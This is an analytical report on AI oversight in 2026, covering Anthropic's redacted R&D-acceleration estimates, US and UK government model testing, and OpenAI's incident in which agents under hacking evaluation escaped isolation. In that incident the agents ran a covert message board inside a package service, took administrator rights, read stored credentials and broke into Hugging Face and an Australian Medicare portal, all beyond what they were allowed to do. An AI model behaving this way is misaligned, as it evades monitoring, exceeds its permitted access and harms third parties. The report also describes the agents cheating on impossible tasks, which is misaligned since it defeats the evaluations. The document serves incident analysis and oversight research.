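Anthropic said in its public August 2026 Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

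METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public statement was defensible as a summary of the central estimate, but it omitted this uncertainty, which is most of what a reader needs when an estimate is so close to a threshold.

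Outsiders can't repeat the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Speeding up other developers is a real safety concern, though the argument is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR was at least free to disclose the redactions and give its highest-level conclusions.

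People who had seen similar evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, based on her colleagues' report, that it already had. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by mid-July.

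### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe these risks to investors. Zinner's newsletter article, credited jointly to a bot, traces the wording through three filings. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report of the same admission. On 10 November, according to Zinner, Anthropic wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

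In the Mythos 5.2 card, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. A forecast is a weaker measurement than a test, but it can give a warning in time to act, which Anthropic's other indicators had failed to do. However, readers can't judge this forecast because Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

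It is also unclear what Anthropic must do in response to the finding. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic had not named any such model. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic had also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. He said the delay had let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than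 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

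## Government model testing in the United States and Britain

METR could check Anthropic's estimates only because the company let it see the data. A government has more leverage over developers than a nonprofit does, and it has no product of its own to release. Britain and the United States each set up a public body to test advanced AI models, both originally called the AI Safety Institute. Neither can order a company to submit a model, so they too depend on developers' consent. Britain has given its testers far more money, but White House decisions in 2026 restricted the work of both bodies.

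### Remits and budgets

Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) after the first global AI safety summit, in 2023. AISI tests the most advanced models to assess what they can do and how people might misuse them, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The American institute dates from the Biden administration and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. According to NIST's list of the institute's work, it tested models and wrote guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using "super intelligence", President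 Trump's preferred term for AI.

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the annual budget of Britain's AISI at about £66 million and says the government gave it £240 million in 2025. The larger sum is more than three and a half times the annual budget, so it probably covers several years' work. The American centre gets $10 million a year. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* calls the centre "tiny", reports that staff have left, and puts its budget at about one-eighth of AISI's.

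The difference matters because thorough tests take a lot of work. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a chapter of an online textbook, cites a study of AI research ability in which human experts spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks to provide a standard for comparison. That figure excludes the time spent designing and testing the tasks.

### From unreleased American models to Chinese ones

In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They called their findings preliminary and warned, in a passage that CeSIA quotes, that they had worked in "a limited time period with finite resources". They wrote that more time and resources could have widened the findings and changed the conclusions. The warning would have been more useful with a list of the tests that the institutes had wanted to run but could not.

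The table counts the model evaluations that the American body has published, based mainly on NIST's list as of late November 2026. That list omits at least one report, on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The table includes that report, but the list may omit others, so the totals are minimums.

| Year | Published evaluations | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both before release and jointly with Britain |
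| 2025 | 2 | A group of DeepSeek models; Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 2026 | 4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3, jointly with Britain; GLM-5.3 |

The number of reports went up, but their subject changed. Both evaluations from 2024 examined unreleased American models. All six since then have examined Chinese models that were already available, with American models included for comparison. The rise in yearly totals is therefore misleading as a measure of public testing, because the public no longer gets the centre's findings on American models before their release.

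A similar count for Britain would understate its work, because AISI sometimes reports on several models together. In July 2026, for example, it published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in one place, where it also cited internal tests from 2025.

The reports also came to cover fewer dangers. The evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked. The joint July report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is preliminary and covers only cyber, as its title indicates. There was good reason to hurry, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. Testers who wanted to report before then had at most 11 days.

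The Kimi K3 tests were also easier than a real attack. TechInformed reports that the model completed an attack on a simulated network, but the network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. The model also faced no penalty for commands that would have set off alarms. The result shows that Kimi K3 could follow the route to the end, but gives little idea of how often it would succeed against a company with a security team. In a separate test of 41 tasks involving flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

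When the American centre worked alone, it sometimes tested more widely. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the model's release, and compared its general and cyber abilities with those of American models. It also tested whether attackers could hijack the model when it acted as an agent, and how many sensitive biological questions its safeguards blocked. The biological result is a refusal rate, one of the proxies that *FUSE* criticised. It is an even weaker proxy for an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) because, as CAISI acknowledges, people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

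Other reports dealt with questions that have little to do with dangerous capabilities. In 2025 CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration ordered the comparison, which Lutnick presented as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro again examined price, and found the model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Knowing how far China is behind is useful to a government, but a model that trails American ones in performance, price and adoption can still help someone build a weapon.

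Testers may have emphasized cyber because the danger was greatest there, as AI models were breaking into real systems in 2026. But cyber tests are also easier to run with a small staff, since a computer can often check whether an attack worked. CeSIA notes that very few people know enough about both AI evaluation and biology to test a model's biological risks properly. Either explanation is consistent with the pattern of reports, so the reports alone can't distinguish between them.

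### What happened in Washington in 2026

In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. His successor resigned after a few months. As of November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

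On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order told agencies to create a voluntary scheme in which the government could examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before their developers gave other trusted partners access. Under the order, the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

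About a week later, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. White House officials had also made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. But the same report says that the centre was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies, so the halt in publication does not show that testing stopped.

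The halt in publication ended for at least some kinds of report. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", and that Congress had begun asking why in August. But NIST's list includes assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that were not there in early June. It also includes a later document on how to prepare for and respond to incidents during AI training and evaluation. The officials may have lifted the ban quietly or made an exception for Chinese models. The ban can't have originally caused the lack of reports on American models, because the published evaluations had already switched to Chinese models the year before.

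In October the administration moved to bring the centre closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff had been informally asked to report to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

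### Britain's loss of access

Washington also interfered with the better-funded tester, Britain's AISI. In September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

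Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, reported this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and that its relationships with developers let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Focusing on the biggest advances is a sensible use of limited staff, but AISI missed Mythos 5.1 because it lacked access, not because it had given the model low priority.

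On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so the restriction was brief, at least officially. But early access is useful mainly because testers can find problems while the developer still has time to fix them, and AISI can't recover that time by testing a model after its release.

### What money explains

Shortages of money and staff probably limited how many models the American centre could test and how deeply. The 2024 report says the same of its own tests, and AI experts told the Wall Street Journal that the centre was underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad. The centre has also relied on a private company, Scale AI, for one of its new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale developed with the centre. The questions have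 both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train their models on them.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the partnership gave it a test in an area that its earlier public reports had largely neglected. That is a real gain in scope for a body with $10 million a year, but it sacrifices some independence, since Scale builds testing systems for private companies as well as governments.

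A lack of money doesn't explain the instruction to stop publishing. Releasing a finished assessment costs little compared with carrying it out, and CAISI completed its work on GLM-5.2 a month after officials gave the instruction. It also doesn't explain the dismissal of a director after a few days, though changes of leadership can themselves cause shortages if experienced staff leave. Britain's AISI had about eight times the budget of its American counterpart and still couldn't test Mythos 5.1, because access depended on a company and a foreign government.

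Politicians also decide budgets, so a shortage cannot always be separated from a political decision. But the $10 million given to the centre is public, and anyone can compare it with AISI's budget and argue that it is too low. Outsiders learned of the June instruction only because people familiar with it spoke to a newspaper.

Governments can have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help future attackers, and officials may want time to repair government systems first. Testers with security clearances could also widen the scope of some checks. OpenAI downgraded its nuclear tests partly because it had no access to classified information, which government scientists could provide. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter makes the risks to consumers,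 privacy and civil rights secondary. He argued that decisions with such large consequences should be explained in public.

Some gaps would remain even with more money and openness, because some testing methods haven't been developed yet. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of AI agents, said that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Funding could speed up research on better methods.

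A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, for tests of cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Reviewers would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If they missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of testers might mean that a model is released before anyone has finished checking it.

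## OpenAI's response to the warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their permitted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government review before release would probably not have prevented this incident, OpenAI's most serious of the year, because it happened during internal tests and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July. In a technical report on 26 August, the company described what they noticed and how they responded.

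Staff who respond to an incident like this have to find out whether the affected service works again and whether the agents are still isolated. Agents can use a perfectly working service to get out, so confirming that the service works reveals little about containment.

### The observation in May and the alert in June

Agents under test could install software through an internal package service. OpenAI meant to keep most of them off the internet and apart from one another. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

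Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, which was evidence that the agents were no longer isolated. OpenAI does not identify the team or report that it took any action or told anyone. The decision to let an evaluation continue came later, on 27 June. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, conflates the two events by writing that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run.

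The lost month mattered partly because OpenAI was still training the model that later led the attack, and the message board and the route to the internet were open during that training. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as the run went on, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. If staff had stopped the runs in May, they might have prevented the escapes and some of this learning.

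On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that agents were using the package service to post messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The responders seem to have been trying to establish where the scanning came from. They identified the source correctly, which may have reassured them, since people expect hacking in a hacking test. But the finding was also strong evidence that the agents had gone beyond their assigned targets. This account of their thinking is a guess, because OpenAI gives no grounds for the advice to continue, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains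 essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have thought the activity harmless or doubted that they had the authority to stop someone else's experiment.

They also appear to have missed the most serious problem, which was that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before. OpenAI does not record anyone noticing this until 5 July.

### The outage and the restart

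Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the package service made it crash. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone or something had taken control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses they knew about and reported a flaw to the software's vendor. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

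OpenAI's response was quick and competent by the usual standards of computer security. It restored the service and blocked the known way of taking it over. Closing the hole and canceling the stolen passwords is usually enough to shut out a human intruder, but here the intruders were the agents being tested, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board at that point and did not see the significance of communication between agents. An internal team had seen agents using the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June, but this information had not reached the people who ran the July response.

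OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, about 12 hours after it came back. The failures would have reassured someone checking only whether the repair worked, but the attempts also suggested that agents were still trying to get out.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. It's hard to say whether a more careful restart would have stopped them, because they used flaws that nobody knew about, in an environment that OpenAI had already tested. But staff don't need to know about a flaw to notice that a system has an internet connection it shouldn't have. They could have watched the first runs for such a connection and agreed beforehand to stop if they saw one.

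### The alert on 19 July and the link to Hugging Face

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between the restart and 19 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual account activity in the package service, caused by agents attacking OpenAI's own network. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a different problem prompted the investigation that revealed OpenAI's part in that attack.

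The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in a system where OpenAI kept passwords and keys, and took control of a machine that hosted the package service.

This time the responders did deal with containment. In the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in on its own systems. OpenAI then blocked all ExploitGym runs and cut off the agents' network access. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model, but it found one more version from the same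 family still running and shut that down on 29 July.

OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) called its test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the warnings in May and June. It labelled the findings preliminary, so it may not yet have connected the earlier events. By late August it had connected them. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should have". The record fits "should have" better. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

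### Which activity OpenAI monitored

OpenAI had automated monitors that checked models' actions, and the reasoning many models write out as they work, for signs of cheating or sabotage. These monitors mainly covered the coding agents that OpenAI's staff used, not research workloads such as evaluations. OpenAI adds in the companion post that it also monitored many of its most advanced training runs, but that no such monitor ran on the evaluations in this incident.

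An outsider who heard that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning could easily have assumed that this covered tests of hacking ability run without the usual safeguards, where monitoring was most needed. Testers have to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse, but they can leave on a monitor that only reads what the model writes. There is no sign that OpenAI had ever monitored these tests more closely, so this was not strictly scope drift, but its monitoring did not keep up as the agents became more capable.

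OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, and a new kind of escape might be harder to recognise. An alert also helps only if responders act on it, and on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, they investigated one and let the run continue.

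### The causes that OpenAI gives

Most of OpenAI's explanation in the technical report concerns the agents, which looked for ways to cheat, rarely gave up, and took up goals that other agents passed to them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also cites the unknown software flaws and its failure to extend its usual safeguards to internal tests. It does not blame a shortage of staff or money anywhere in the report.

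OpenAI writes that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it required expertise from several teams. In the companion post, it also acknowledges that weaknesses in escalation contributed. This fits the sequence of events, since a security team would naturally treat a compromised server as something to repair, while a specialist in AI behaviour might have been more alarmed by the message board.

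A company's account of its own failure may leave out causes that would embarrass it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report of 29 September. The newspaper had seen emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. If this is right, the release schedule helps explain why nobody was monitoring the evaluations. It explains the advice of 27 June less well, since there is no evidence that the on-call staff were thinking about release dates.

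David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, argues more broadly in an essay in The Atlantic that the company fixes problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The July rebuild is a fair example, since it closed the hole that agents had already used.

Staffing could have played some part, because 27 June was a Saturday, 5 and 19 July were Sundays, and the outage fell on a national holiday. OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on duty, and a full team might have made the same decisions. Money was probably not the obstacle, since by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

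### The promised reforms

OpenAI promised to change how it monitors for incidents and who decides how to respond, in addition to the pauses in training it announced in August. The table lists each main promise, the failure it addresses, and evidence that would show whether OpenAI is keeping it.

| Promise | Failure it addresses | Evidence that OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend monitoring to all training and tests with tools, for the most capable models | No monitor on the ExploitGym runs | Share of runs monitored, with a list of exceptions |
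| Page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts | Slow response on 19 July | Time from each alert to the first human reply, including at weekends |
| Pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Run left going on 27 June | Time of every pause, and the reason for every alert dismissed |
| Set severity triggers, such as attempts to leave the environment or unauthorised coordination between agents | Leaders unaware of the message board | The list of triggers, and drills showing that the right people hear of them |
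| Settle who may pause a run, notify outsiders or approve a restart | Restart on 7 July | A named approver for each restart, with proof that the agents were isolated |

The 30-minute rule is the most specific of these promises. Under it, responders need a reason to let a run continue rather than a reason to stop it. By contrast, the NASA engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing had to justify their concern.

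The rule's wording doesn't make clear which alerts it covers. OpenAI describes it in connection with alerts from the reasoning monitors, but the alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from other kinds of monitoring. The severity triggers are supposed to cover ordinary security signals as well, so OpenAI may intend the rule to apply to both. OpenAI also has to decide what counts as a false positive. The 27 June alert was accurate, but the responders concluded that it didn't require them to stop anything. Under the new rule, an accurate alert should lead to a pause, unless staff start to classify "real but expected" activity as a false positive.

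A responder who has only 30 minutes to justify an expensive experiment may also dismiss the alert too readily, much as auditors short of time sign off on steps they have not finished. OpenAI could check for this by having someone from another team reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed alerts.

Several of the changes were unfinished in August. OpenAI lists the severity triggers and the tools for halting evaluations across the company under "Changes made", but describes both as still in development. It is adding the new rules to an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on critical safety incidents, with headings for triage, investigation and external reporting. Since OpenAI already had a written plan, records of how staff handled real alerts will be much better evidence of improvement than another document.

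Evidence from the following months is mixed. Robinson cites a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, which suggests that responders can make the right decision but lack a reliable way to carry it out. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it remains committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. Those colleagues are among the people most likely to know if a responder ignores the 30-minute rule.

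### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model was working on a question about public spending on medicines when it broke into an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved data that was not public but did not reach any patient records. Nine days later, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the ExploitGym run.

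Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that responders in June or early July searched for victims outside the company. Even if they had, they might have missed this one, because it may have involved different runs. OpenAI discovered it in August, after the Hugging Face attack led the company to review old training and evaluation records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents that the government released in November:

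- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" by email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an inbox meant for tips from the public.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff found the email during a daily check.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline.
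- On 19 September, the prime minister's office heard about it.

Some of the delay therefore occurred on Australia's side. But the agency took only five days to confirm the problem and shut the portal, while OpenAI had known about it for four weeks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon also told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. As in the July outage, staff treated the event as a software flaw, when the Australian government most needed to know that an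 American company's AI had broken into its systems.

The extra weeks of checking didn't produce an accurate account either. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and Services Australia's minister received the same assurance in a briefing on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reports on that statement, lists credentials among what the model had retrieved. An early notice with a warning that the facts might change would have been more useful than a late one that was wrong on this point.

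Kwon drew much the same lesson. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Early notices could raise false alarms and take up the time of security teams that have real attacks to deal with. It seems worth taking that risk for a confirmed break-in at a national health service.

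OpenAI had little legal guidance. Fortune (2026) reports that no American legislation required disclosure of such incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days and the gravest within two. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Those reports go to regulators, not the public, and Constantin notes that the European rules may not cover an internal model. The rules didn't require OpenAI to tell Australia anything, but 29 days is longer than any of these limits.

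In September OpenAI set a target of publicly disclosing incidents within six business days if they are "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the 12-day period would have ended on 28 August. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so it could meet the target while taking as long as before. A deadline that starts when staff first record an incident would be harder to extend.

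In one encouraging case, KBC reports that OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to real-time monitoring. That happened in the week before he testified, when the company was under intense scrutiny in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It could show whether the improvement is general by publishing the dates on which it discovered each incident and told the organisation.

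## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI also let three outside researchers study how its agents behaved during the Hugging Face attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. They stated which questions they were allowed to ask, how much of the evidence they had and how they read it, so outsiders can compare what the investigation was meant to cover with what it actually covered far more closely than usual.

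### The questions METR wanted and the questions it got

METR had just publicly proposed what such an investigation should cover, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR wanted investigators to find out which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and how their reasoning developed. It also wanted them to look for root causes, for instance by asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

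On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The table compares them with METR's proposal. It draws on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which lists what the agreement covered and what it left out.

| Matter | In METR's proposal? | In the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and whether they were in use or only under test | Yes | Included |
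| The agents' prompts and instructions | Yes | Included |
| The sequence of their main actions | Yes | Included |
| Their reasoning, and how it changed | Yes | Included |
| Active steps to conceal what they did | Yes | Included |
| Collaboration between agents | Yes | Included |
| Whether the test itself contributed | No | Included at OpenAI's request |
| Whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern | Yes | Excluded |
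| Whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Yes | Excluded |
| How the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it | Yes | Excluded |
| How well the safeguards worked | Partly | Excluded |
| How far the security breach extended | Not clearly | Excluded |
| OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies | Partly | Excluded |
| Events before 26 June or after 13 July | Not limited by date | Excluded |

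The investigation mostly covers what the agents did in one incident and excludes questions about why OpenAI's models behave this way and how well the company guards against it.

Of the seven questions, only the one OpenAI added, about the test, is directly about causes. The investigators concluded that the test did contribute. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. But it could also give up, so its training probably matters too. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they acted on requests from the message board. The agreement didn't allow the investigators to pursue this.

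The agreement covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the investigators' evidence came from the last seven. OpenAI chose the start date because an agent first gained administrator rights over OpenAI's package service that day, and the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened then. OpenAI had wiped the message board when it replaced the package service on 6 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript (the record of an agent's actions and reasoning) from before the wipe. OpenAI assured them that they weren't missing any critical steps.

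The question about a wider pattern became more pressing within two weeks of publication. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an old German wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The people who found the posts believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They could read the public wiki but not the agents' private reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had seen agents' reasoning, but had agreed not to look into other incidents. According to Fortune, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer.

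### Six days in OpenAI's offices

OpenAI invited the investigators for two days from the evening of 29 July, then asked them back on 5–6 and 15–16 August. They could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where Cotra said they stayed until ten each night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which carries a New York Times report. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

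The investigators had very little time but plenty of computing power. As usual, METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, which the team valued at about $400,000. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.

The outside investigators had no access to the main model, an unreleased one that ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution after what the model had done, but it ruled out important experiments, such as testing whether the model would still join an attack when its own task was solvable. In its July proposal, METR had wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to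 reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for the data they wanted.

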